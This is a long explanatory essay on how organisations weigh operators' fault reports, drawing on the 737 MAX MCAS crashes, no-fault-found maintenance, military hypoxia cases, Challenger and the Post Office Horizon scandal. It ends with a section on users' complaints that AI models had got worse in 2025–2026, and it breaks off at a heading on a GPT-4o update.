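Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like older 737s, so that pilots would need little extra training. MCAS used readings from an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the reading was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, for up to 10 seconds at a time. The pilot could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. To stop it for good, the crew had to cut off the stabiliser's motor with two other switches. A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

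On the evening of 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew from Bali to Jakarta in a MAX with a newly installed angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, a warning that the wing is about to stall, and kept shaking for the rest of the flight. His airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, and the nose kept dropping. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor and continued to Jakarta.

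In the aircraft's log, the captain recorded the disagreements in airspeed and altitude and a warning light for the system that gives the controls their feel. He did not mention the shaking control column or the use of the cut-off switches. Mechanics cleaned parts of the air-pressure system and an electrical connector, found nothing wrong in ground tests, and released the aircraft for the next morning. This was reasonable given what he had written, because a blockage in the air-pressure system can also produce false airspeeds and altitudes. A report that the column shook when the wing was not close to stalling would have pointed more clearly to the angle-of-attack sensor. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's accident investigators, found that the fault went unrepaired after an incomplete log entry.

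In a separate report to the airline, the captain wrote that the stabiliser had been moving the wrong way. He attributed this to the speed trim system, an older function that also adjusts the stabiliser. He described the symptom correctly but misidentified the cause, though he could hardly have named a function that Boeing had not told pilots about.

A warning that the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have helped the Lion Air captain. Boeing had intended the warning to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had also paid for an optional indicator, fewer than 20% of MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, planned to correct it in 2020, and did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the crash. The Lion Air aircraft did not display the warning, so the captain could not record it.

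The crew that took off the next morning reported flight control and altitude problems to air traffic control, according to the NTSB's *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. Euronews (2019) groups the causes as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

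### What pilots learned about MCAS

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, and the FAA made similar instructions mandatory the next day. Both described the repeated nose-down movement and told crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which ends with the cut-off switches. Neither mentioned MCAS, though the FAA had named it in a draft before taking the name out. The agency's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later said that an unfamiliar name could confuse crews in an emergency, when they needed to recognise a runaway stabiliser rather than troubleshoot a system.

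A pilot can press the right switches without knowing why the stabiliser is moving, but has to recognise the problem first. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that a failed sensor gave pilots different cues from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser. She thought the FAA's long list of possible warnings did too little to help pilots tell what was happening, and that the agency should have required training.

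Airlines pressed Boeing for more information, and on 10 November it sent them a description of MCAS. Most MAX pilots had not heard of it before. On 27 November, Boeing officials met representatives of the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines' 15,000 pilots, at its headquarters in Fort Worth, Texas. At the meeting, which was recorded, one Boeing official described MCAS as "just a little bit of software in the flight control system". When the pilots raised the danger of relying on one sensor, Boeing replied that a trained pilot was part of the system and served as the backup. A union official objected that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

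The American pilots were disputing Boeing's assumption about how pilots would behave, a subject on which they were experts, rather than reporting a malfunction they had experienced. Boeing does not appear to have told them that in a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found at least six internal Boeing documents that noted the session, and Boeing could not find any record of having told the FAA about it. It isn't clear whether the officials in Fort Worth knew about the session.

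They told the pilots that the corrected software would be ready in perhaps six weeks. It was still unfinished when the Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed 15 weeks later.

### Confidential reports from US pilots

Other American pilots sent reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they think affects safety. The FAA pays for the system but does not receive the names of the people who report, because they would be reluctant to describe their own mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences.

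If someone unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and it does not apply to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

NASA's analysts read the reports and can phone the sender of a report to ask questions. They then remove names and other identifying details and return the part of the form that identifies the sender. NASA publishes many of the reports in a database and warns that they are unverified. It also cautions that people choose whether to report, so the number of reports on a subject does not show how common the problem is.

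In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, two crews told ASRS that the nose of their MAX had dropped within seconds after they switched on the autopilot. They recovered by switching the autopilot off. Another captain complained that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Newspapers found these reports in the database after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and some readers took them as early warnings about MCAS.

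The two autopilot reports were probably not about MCAS, which operated only in manual flight. The crews may have had a real problem with the autopilot or set it incorrectly. They may also have been quicker to report a dropping nose because they had just read about one. The captain's complaint about the manual was much easier to check, since anyone could look for MCAS in the manual.

Confidentiality makes reports like those about the autopilot hard to follow up. To find out why the nose dropped, an engineer would want the aircraft's flight recorder data, but once NASA has removed the airline's name and the exact date, nobody outside NASA can tell which aircraft to examine. Readers also can't always tell whether two similar accounts come from separate flights. A public database is therefore better for suggesting what to investigate than for proving what happened. NASA can ask questions and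 send a warning to the FAA or the manufacturer before it removes the reporter's details, so the best chance to confirm a report is in the first days.

A warning has to reach someone who can act on it, even if nobody can confirm it. In March 2020, a year after the second crash, FAA Administrator Stephen Dickson told Congress that the agency had arranged for him to receive regular reports on complaints pilots made through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and the FAA's own hotline.

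### The FAA's risk estimate

On 3 December 2018 the FAA estimated what would happen if Boeing never corrected MCAS. It assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake. Even with the new instructions in force, it expected 15.4 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure puts that lifetime at 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts it at about 45. A review board at the FAA's Seattle office considered the estimate on 11 December, and the aircraft kept flying.

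Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX immediately. He said he knew of no other airliner with such a high estimate, and that the totals for other types were 10 or fewer. But lifetime totals depend on how many aircraft the manufacturer expects to sell, and Boeing expected to sell many. The total was also of little use in judging a temporary grounding, because the FAA expected the correction by July 2019 and the relevant risk was that of a crash before then.

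The FAA's own figures allow a rough calculation. If 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years each, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 crashes amount to one in about 9,350 aircraft-years. Airlines had about 240 MAX aircraft at the time of the Lion Air crash and were receiving more than 30 a month. An average of about 400 would therefore have been in service over the eight months to the end of July:

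- Exposure: 400 × 8/12 ≈ 267 aircraft-years
- Chance of another crash: 267 ÷ 9,350 ≈ 0.029, or about 3%

With a 45-year life, the chance would be about 2%.

Grounding the fleet was justified if the chance of a crash exceeded the cost of grounding divided by the loss from a crash, counting the lives lost. If grounding until July would have cost half as much as a crash, that threshold would be 50%, far above the FAA's estimate of 3%. If it would have cost only a twentieth as much, the threshold would still be 5%. On either assumption, letting the aircraft fly was defensible given the FAA's estimate.

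Whether grounding was justified depended almost entirely on the share of crews assumed to fail, because the expected number of crashes rises in proportion to that share. If one crew in six failed, the expected number would have been close to 0.5 by July, enough to justify even the more expensive grounding. A failure rate of two crews in 100 would have been enough to justify the cheaper one.

By December there was already some evidence about the share of crews who would fail to handle the fault. Two Lion Air crews were known to have faced it in flight, and the second had crashed. If one crew in 100 fails, the chance of a crash within the first two encounters is about 2%. If one in six fails, the chance is about 31%, or 15 times as high. Two cases are not many, other crews may have dealt with the fault without anyone recognising it, and later crews had instructions that these two lacked. But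 the evidence was strong enough that the FAA should have tested its assumption.

Ordinary airline crews could have been tested in a simulator with the control column shaking and several warnings sounding. The US National Transportation Safety Board later criticised Boeing for not accounting for these simultaneous alerts when it assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that the startle of a sudden emergency "is real and it is huge".

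The FAA also made its December 2018 estimate before it had examined MCAS closely. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's certification engineers first reviewed the function in detail after the Lion Air crash, and that some of them only then learned how all of it worked, according to Insurance Journal (2020). That review began in January 2019. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* describes a later audit, in which the inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that gaps in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. An expert panel convened by the National Academies of Sciences reviewed how the FAA estimates risk and made 13 recommendations. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent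 report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

An FAA spokesman defended the agency by saying, "It was clear from the beginning that an unsafe condition existed," according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*. He added that risk analyses like the FAA's often overstate the danger to be safe. Boeing said that the bulletin, the FAA's instructions and the schedule for the correction were all consistent with the agency's analysis. An interim precaution was in place, and the first Lion Air crew had shown that the cut-off switches could work.

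That argument is fairly good against a complete grounding in December, but it does not explain why the FAA took no intermediate step. The agency could have required a simulator session on MCAS failures, or a working sensor-disagreement warning on every aircraft. Either would have cost far less than grounding the fleet. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes. In January 2019 it proposed that pilots need only read about MCAS, which it said did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". On 1 March the FAA official responsible for evaluating the training doubted that reading would be enough, but agreed to test the proposal on 13 March.

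### From the second crash to the US grounding

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa in clear weather, killing all 157 people on board. Before anyone had read the flight recorders, regulators knew that a second nearly new MAX had crashed soon after take-off and that its climb and descent had reportedly been erratic.

China grounded its MAX aircraft on 11 March, citing the similarities between the two crashes. By the next day Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Malaysia and Singapore had done the same, along with several other countries and many individual airlines. The British regulator said it was acting as a precaution because it did not have enough information from the flight recorder. The European Union's safety agency said it could not exclude a similar cause. These regulators had little evidence beyond the similarities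 between the crashes.

The FAA had equally little information but drew the opposite conclusion. On 11 March it told other countries that outside reports were comparing the crash with Lion Air's, but that it had no data to support any conclusions or action. On the evening of 12 March its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that a review of the aircraft's performance showed "no systemic performance issues" and that no other authority had provided data to justify a grounding.

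The FAA was right not to count the other groundings as new evidence, since they were all based on the same resemblance between the two crashes. But the clean record Elwell cited was weak evidence too. US airlines had only 74 of the world's 387 MAX aircraft, and MCAS was dangerous mainly when a sensor failed, so most aircraft would have flown normally whether or not the fault was real.

On the morning of 13 March, Boeing's safety vice-president, Beth Pasztor, asked for an urgent call with Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety. Bahrami later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that Boeing overlaid the flight paths of the Ethiopian and Lion Air aircraft and pointed out how closely they matched. Boeing's investigator at the crash site also reported that searchers had found a flap actuator, which moves the flaps, in the retracted position. Bahrami walked to Elwell's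 office and told him they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA announced the grounding at 3 pm.

The FAA cited newly refined satellite data and evidence from the crash site when it grounded the MAX. Satellites had picked up position and altitude signals from the aircraft, and analysts had spent the days since the crash cleaning up the data. Canada's transport minister had grounded the MAX a few hours earlier because of the same signals, although he said they were not conclusive.

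The flight paths were the stronger evidence, because MCAS would produce repeated dives and recoveries in the same pattern and few other failures would. The flap actuator mattered mostly because finding it extended would almost have ruled out MCAS, which did not operate with the flaps extended. Finding it retracted only left MCAS possible, since airliners retract their flaps soon after take-off anyway.

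By a rough estimate, the resemblance between the two crashes was enough on its own to justify a two-week grounding on 11 March, while investigators read the recorders, if it led regulators to think a shared cause at least 30% likely. Two weeks would have cost far less than a grounding until July. If eight months on the ground cost half as much as a crash, two weeks cost about 3% as much. If the crashes shared a cause and another would follow at the same interval of 19 weeks, the chance of a crash in the next two weeks was about 10%. Dividing 3% by 10% gives the 30% threshold. The FAA also already knew that MCAS was unsafe and that Boeing had not corrected it, which made a shared cause much more plausible than it would have been for two unexplained crashes.

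The best argument for waiting is that early accounts of a crash are often wrong, and that people who have just heard about one failure tend to see it again. Because the FAA had certified the aircraft, its grounding would also have carried more weight than any other country's and might have been hard to reverse if the two crashes had proved unrelated. The calculation for a two-week grounding assumes that the FAA could lift it after two weeks. The grounding it called temporary was still in force 18 months later, but it lasted that long because the fault was real and because Boeing and regulators found further problems while correcting it. If the recorders had shown an unrelated cause, the FAA would have had good reason to end the grounding within weeks.

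The FAA's three-day delay did not lead to another crash. Its December decision had stood for three months and relied on an assumption about pilots that the agency had not tested. On 14 February, less than four weeks before the second crash, Bahrami and his colleagues had described the Lion Air accident to two committee leaders as a "one-off".

### The Alaska Airlines restriction

In a later case, an airline restricted an aircraft's flights instead of grounding it. On 7 December 2023, and again on 3 and 4 January 2024, a warning light on an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 indicated a fault in the automatic control of cabin pressure. The system had a backup, and the flights continued safely. The airline kept the aircraft in service but stopped using it for long flights over water, such as those to Hawaii, so that it could reach an airport quickly if the light came on again. The airline also ordered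 further maintenance, which mechanics had not completed by 5 January.

On that day a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out at about 16,000 feet soon after the aircraft left Portland, Oregon. The crew returned to the airport with 177 people on board, and nobody died. The NTSB's final investigation traced the accident to four missing bolts, which Boeing workers had not replaced after opening the panel at the factory, and did not attribute it to the pressurisation fault. Many people had assumed that the pressurisation warnings were early signs of a loose panel, but within days of the accident the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said there was no indication of a connection.

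On the evidence, the airline never received a warning about the door plug, so it did not ignore one. It did not predict the accident either. Keeping the aircraft near airports was a sensible response to an intermittent fault in a system with a backup, whether or not an accident followed. The restriction may also have helped by luck, because being near an airport limits the harm from almost any loss of cabin pressure, whereas replacing the pressure controller would not have fixed the bolts.

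## Why organisations doubt the people who report

The Bureau of Ordnance, AECL and the FAA could each give reasons for doubting what operators told them. A reason for doubt is sound if it applies more often to false reports than to true ones, but many common reasons apply about equally to both. In engineering, a very common reason is that nobody could find the fault afterwards.

### Faults that do not appear on test

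When a pilot reports a fault in an aircraft's electronics, mechanics often replace the suspect unit and send it to a workshop. If the workshop finds nothing wrong, it records "no fault found" and returns the unit to stock. *No Fault Found events in maintenance engineering Part 1* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) reviews two decades of research and reports that most avionics engineers put the no-fault-found rate at 30% to 50% for any given system.

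Measured rates of "no fault found" depend on what people count. British Airways suspected in 1993 that a third of its unscheduled component removals ended with no fault found. A task force could confirm only 13.8% for the previous year, but these still cost £17.6 million. Cranfield University's *What are the safety implications of no fault found?* describes software that read maintenance work orders and classed 23.7% of them as no fault found. According to the Joint Intermittent Testing Working Group, as many as half of the electronic components entering US military maintenance can be classed this way, at a cost of about $3 billion a year. *Taking Aim at Hard-to-Hit, Intermittent Wiring Faults with Improved Test Equipment*, from the US manufacturing research group NCMS, puts the cost at about $2 billion.

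Even when the rate is 50%, fewer than half of the pilots' reports may have been false, because mechanics in a hurry often replace several units at once. If they replace three units to fix one real fault, the workshop should find the faulty unit and record "no fault found" for the other two. The rate would then be two-thirds, even though the pilot was right.

The verdict also covers faulty units that pass the test. Suppose half of the units reaching a workshop are faulty and its test detects 60% of the faulty ones. Out of 100 units, the workshop would find 30 faulty and pass the other 70. More than a quarter of those 70 units (20) would return to stock still faulty.

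*A research study of no fault found in the Royal Air Force* (Hockley and Lacey, 2017) drew on questionnaires and interviews with more than 70 maintenance staff from seven aircraft fleets. The staff said that ground tests did not reproduce the temperature, vibration and altitude of flight, and no workshop could reproduce the forces of a tight turn on a bench. When one workshop used an environmental chamber, it found problems that its normal tests had missed. Loose connections and poor solder joints, which Khan and colleagues list among the best-known causes of no-fault-found results, may appear only under such conditions.

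Some reports were wrong or unhelpful. Inexperienced aircrew sometimes stressed irrelevant details or might have caused the fault themselves. Inexperienced engineers could also misread a good report. Misunderstanding is probably more common among untrained users. Khan and colleagues cite an analysis in which about 63% of the mobile phones that British buyers returned as faulty had no detectable fault.

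Repeated reports about one unit should outweigh a clean test, but the air force often failed to connect the reports. Staff below the rank of corporal generally had no access to a fault's history, so they could repeat a repair that had already failed. Many also wrote "tested satis" instead of "no fault found", out of pride or under pressure. As a result, managers underestimated how often their tests failed to explain a report.

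Several engineers want to change the verdict's name to "fault not found", so that it describes the result of the search. Baker (2019) goes further and argues that operators do not report imaginary faults, so maintenance staff can be confident that a real one occurred. The air force interviews don't support that much confidence. A new name may not help much. A construction vehicle manufacturer told researchers that it had tried "trouble not identified", but the term only confused people.

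### Breathing problems in the F-22 and T-45

From 2008, pilots of the US Air Force's F-22 fighter reported dizziness, confusion and other symptoms of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The aircraft makes breathing gas by filtering air from its engines. The Air Force grounded the fleet in May 2011 while it examined this system, and resumed flights in September without having found the cause. In May 2012, two pilots said on national television that they had refused to fly the F-22.

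Investigators had two main theories: that the pilots were getting too little oxygen, or that something was contaminating their air. They found no contaminant at levels that would explain the symptoms. The Air Force had added a charcoal filter to the breathing equipment, but later removed it because it made breathing harder. In 2012 the Air Force concluded that a valve was letting the pilots' pressure vests inflate when they should not have, which made it hard to breathe. The vests are meant to inflate in hard turns, to help pilots withstand the forces. Tests of the oxygen supply alone could not reveal this problem, because it came from how the equipment affected the person wearing it.

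A NASA team that reviewed the F-22 inquiry in 2012 also thought contamination was unlikely to be the cause. It attributed the incidents to several factors acting together, including the vest and the high concentration of oxygen that pilots breathed at lower altitudes. The pilots were therefore right about their symptoms, though those who blamed poisoned air were probably wrong about the cause.

The Navy had a similar problem with the T-45, its two-seat training jet. Instructors and students reported episodes resembling hypoxia, and engineers took oxygen equipment apart without finding a single explanation. At the end of March 2017, more than 100 instructors at three bases refused to fly. The Navy halted T-45 flights in early April, then resumed some at low altitude, where crews could breathe without the oxygen generator.

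That restriction was a good interim precaution. It protected crews from almost any fault in the oxygen generator or its air supply, so the Navy did not have to know which part was failing. The Navy later identified weak airflow from the engine to the generator as a main problem. A generator affected by this could have passed every workshop test that supplied air at the proper pressure.

In 2017 NASA also reviewed breathing problems in the Navy's F/A-18 and EA-18G jets. Its team criticised the Navy for concentrating on the aircraft's parts and paying too little attention to what was happening to the pilot. NASA then measured its own pilots' breathing during flights and found that a breathing system could meet its specifications and still deliver air out of step with a pilot's breaths. In these cases, pilots' symptoms were often the most sensitive sign of a problem, but engineers had treated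 them as less reliable than a bench test.

### Blaming the operator

In November 2010 Captain Jeffrey Haney died when his F-22 crashed in Alaska after a malfunction shut off his normal air supply. An Air Force board found that the cause was his failure to recover from a dive in time. In 2013 the Defense Department's inspector general concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the board's findings.

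Suspecting the operator first can be reasonable, because operator error is often the most common cause of a particular kind of incident. But an operator's error and a mechanical fault can both be present. Finding the error makes the fault less likely only to the extent that the error could have caused the incident by itself.

Awad and Levine (2020) tested how people divide blame in such cases. In five studies, participants read about an imaginary car that had killed a pedestrian. A main driver steered while a second driver watched and could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. In one type of crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved. In the other, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both had made a mistake. Participants used 100-point scales to rate each driver's blame and, in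 most of the studies, how far that driver had caused the death.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the person more, by about 17 points in the first study (786 participants). Part of this gap arose because participants blamed a machine less when its partner was human. A machine that was driving received a blame score of 57 when a human supervised it and 68 when another machine did, although it behaved the same way in both cases.

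The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. It was about 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles, but only 2.6 points in a nationally representative American sample of 2,000. In that sample, 33 of 40 demographic groups blamed the person more. The participants were members of the public judging invented cases, so trained investigators may judge differently.

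The experiments suggest that the bias is most likely to matter when an investigator can find any mistake by the operator, because the machine may then get less attention than it deserves. Such a mistake is usually easy to find. At Tyler, for example, the operator of the Therac-25 had typed the wrong letter and corrected it. Awad and Levine describe rumours that the driver in a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this.

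People also blame operators for failing to do what the machine has made difficult. Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found that participants mainly blamed the driver even when they recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. Boeing made a similar demand of crews in its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS.

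Counting verdicts of "human error" in accident reports does not settle how often operators are at fault, because those verdicts depend partly on what investigators think an error is. *Human error views* examined the wording of 52 Dutch and 45 Australian air accident reports for ten aspects of how investigators treat human error, on the premise that the wording reflects the theory of safety they had applied. If that premise is right, a high count of human error may reflect the investigators' views as much as the crews' actions.

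### Tests that change nobody's mind

Designers know their own system best, so it makes sense to ask them about a reported failure. But they may also have to defend their earlier work, as the Bureau of Ordnance and AECL did. Outside review is the usual remedy, but it works only if reviewers look at new evidence.

Several reviews of the Boeing 787's battery depended on a single test, so the agreement of four organisations added little to it. In 2006 the battery's maker, GS Yuasa, drove a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit. From this one documented test it concluded that a failing cell would not set off its neighbours. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe how Thales, which designed the battery system, used GS Yuasa's figures, Boeing used the analysis by Thales, and the FAA reviewed Boeing's. In January 2013, within the fleet's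 first 52,000 flight hours, two batteries failed in the way the test had supposedly ruled out.

Rae and Alexander call this "probative blindness", meaning that a safety activity gives people more confidence than is justified by what it reveals about real problems. GS Yuasa also scanned every finished battery for defects and rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found that the scanner, at the settings used, could not show the debris and wrinkles it was supposed to detect. A clean scan was therefore almost no evidence that a battery was free of these defects, but it could still reassure anyone who did not know about the settings.

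People can also explain away warnings from tests. Before the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 people, three laboratory tests found that the cement for the well was unstable. The people responsible attributed the results to problems with the tests. Later, the rig's crew lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to check whether the cement was holding, and the pressure rose again, a sign of a leak. They decided that fluid around the pipe was squeezing it, and accepted a reading from a different pipe instead.

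Blaming the test is sometimes correct, but it becomes a bias when people look for errors only in the results they dislike. The crew had expected the well to pass, and so many earlier checks had been favourable that a faulty test seemed more likely than a faulty well. They could have guarded against this by writing down beforehand which readings would mean failure, and by checking a pass as carefully as a failure.

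Hiring outsiders does not solve the problem if they lack the relevant knowledge. Four young workers died during an Australian government programme to insulate homes in 2009 and 2010. The responsible department had hired consultants to help identify risks. At the inquiry, the consultants said they had only run the process and that the department knew the risks. Department staff said they had relied on the consultants as experts. The danger of electrocution had come up at an early meeting with the industry, but the final list of risks did not include training or workplace safety.

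Rae and Alexander chose four disasters or serious incidents with detailed public inquiries, so their study cannot show how often safety checks fail in this way. They present their explanations as hypotheses. Even so, their cases suggest that it is useful for managers to ask, before a test begins, what result would make them stop. If nobody can name one, a clean result should not count against an operator's report.

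### Who has to prove what

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Forecasters expected temperatures below freezing overnight. Rubber rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to keep the hot gas in. They recommended waiting until the joints were at least as warm as on the coldest previous launch, 53 °F (12 °C).

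NASA managers challenged the evidence. The most soot had leaked past the rings on the coldest launch, but some had also leaked past on a launch at 75 °F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then met privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. A joint in the right-hand booster failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

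Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, later told the presidential commission on the accident that his company normally had to show it was ready to fly. That night, he said, it tried to prove that the booster would not work, and it could not. The change in what had to be proved changed the decision, although the evidence was the same. Uncertainty about the rings was enough to stop the launch if Thiokol had to prove it was safe, but not if Thiokol had to prove it was dangerous.

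There was better evidence available than the engineers presented. They had concentrated on the flights with damaged rings, where the effect of temperature was hard to see. The commission added the flights without damage. It counted damage on all four launches at 63 °F or below, and on only three of the 20 at 66 °F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage was:

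(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033, or about 1 in 300

This slightly overstates the case, because the dividing line between cold and warm launches was chosen after the results were known. But the case was strong enough to justify waiting for a warmer day.

The managers had some reason to demand figures, since NASA expected engineers to support their recommendations with data, and a programme that stopped for every unexplained worry would never fly. But they were wrong to demand proof of failure before accepting a short delay, when a failed joint would mean the loss of seven lives and a shuttle. A modest probability of failure would have been enough to meet the action threshold.

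The same demand appeared in 2003, before the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on re-entry. Foam had struck its wing during launch. According to the accident inquiry quoted by Rae and Alexander, managers required engineers to prove that the strike had made the shuttle unsafe. The engineers asked for photographs of the wing from outside sources, but nobody passed the request on, so they had to prove the danger without the evidence most likely to reveal it.

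### The legal presumption that a computer was working

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The rule grew out of an older one for instruments such as watches and speedometers. From 1984, criminal law required the party relying on a computer record to show that the machine had been working correctly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, considered this burdensome and of little use, and Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999.

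The Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, the people who ran its local branches, using evidence from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible. Many said they had taken nothing and the system must be wrong. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office.

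Because of the presumption, sub-postmasters had to produce evidence of an error in a system they could not inspect. They could see the shortfall on the screen, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs and knew about faults at other branches. Many recalled Post Office helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having trouble, which gave them reason to think the fault was their own. Hospitals using the Therac-25 had been in much the same position.

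The Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in these cases, and the reliability of its own accounting system, Horizon, was in question. In 2019 the High Court found that the early version of Horizon had not been remotely robust and that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more.

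Some presumption of reliability is sensible, because courts would waste a great deal of time if prosecutors had to prove that every till receipt and telephone record was reliable. But a fault in a watch is usually obvious, while a large accounting system can work correctly at most branches and fail at one. As with the Therac-25, the system's good overall record is weak evidence about a particular disputed case.

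The old requirement might not have protected the sub-postmasters, because courts had sometimes accepted brief assurances from witnesses who were not computer experts. A better rule would require an organisation to disclose the error logs it holds before it can rely on the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat records produced by software, but the consultation did not itself change the law.

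### How airline investigators judge weak reports

Carl Macrae, who studies how organisations manage risk, spent long periods with airline safety investigators and described their work in *Close Calls* (2014). The investigators received many reports about small events, most of which had harmed nobody. They could not investigate every report in depth, and few reports contained enough evidence to establish a cause.

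The investigators paid less attention to how bad the outcome had been than to what had prevented a worse one. It could be fairly reassuring if a crew caught a mistake because a procedure worked as intended, but if they caught it only because someone happened to look up, the event was a warning that the airline had less protection than it believed, even though the outcome was just as harmless. An investigator can therefore take a report seriously without predicting an accident or accepting the reporter's explanation of the cause.

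They also compared new reports with older ones and looked for details that did not fit what they thought they knew about the operation. When they could not explain a discrepancy, they treated their own ignorance as a reason to ask more questions. They often passed the matter to specialists in flying, training or engineering and followed the investigation. An engineer who records "no fault found" and closes the file instead lets the lack of an explanation end the inquiry.

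The Royal Air Force practised some of these habits. Tornado aircrew used a computerised form to record what the aircraft had been doing when a fault appeared. One repair facility kept a database of how often each unit came back and how long it had run between visits, so staff could identify and quarantine units with recurring faults. Hockley and Lacey recommend better debriefs and wider tracking of repeat faults, both of which can be done without first deciding whether the pilot is right.

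Macrae's fieldwork shows how experienced investigators reason, but he did not measure whether their airlines had fewer accidents as a result. Airlines also have advantages that other organisations may lack, including flight recorders, crews trained to report and years of earlier cases for comparison. An organisation receiving its first report about a new kind of machine has no earlier cases to compare it with, so it has to rely more on going back to the reporter quickly and preserving whatever the machine recorded.

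## Users' complaints that AI models had got worse, 2025–2026

Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, released several changes that made their products worse. Many users noticed, but often could offer little evidence beyond a feeling that the answers were worse than before.

Users had made this complaint before, and no one had confirmed it. In the second half of 2023 they accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied changing its models significantly after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

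### Chance and rising expectations

An AI model's output is partly random, so the model can fail today at a task it managed yesterday. Suppose someone gives a model 20 tasks a week and it fails at 20% of them. It will average four failures a week, but in about 9% of weeks it will fail seven or more times by chance. If a million people use the model this way, about 87,000 of them will have such a week at any given time, and each could sincerely report a decline. Users see only their own sessions, so they cannot tell a bad week from a worse model. The developer can tell the difference only by checking whether complaints have become more common than usual.

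Users' standards also change. Rzeczpospolita's *Czy inteligencja botów obniża się?* describes a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena. There, people put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer, declare a tie or click "both are bad". For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% but rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Returning voters became stricter, and newcomers were 11.6 points more critical in their first vote than newcomers a year earlier. The rise persisted regardless of language, question difficulty or answer length. The researchers attribute it to people getting used to better models.

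The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024, which includes the months when users were complaining about GPT-4. The study is close to a verdict of "no fault found", since people came to judge unchanged models more harshly. It doesn't rule out that GPT-4 got worse, because the researchers examined votes and not OpenAI's changes. It does show that developers should expect some growth in complaints even if they change nothing. Such growth is gradual and affects everyone, so it doesn't explain well a sudden jump in complaints or a symptom that only some users have.

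### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

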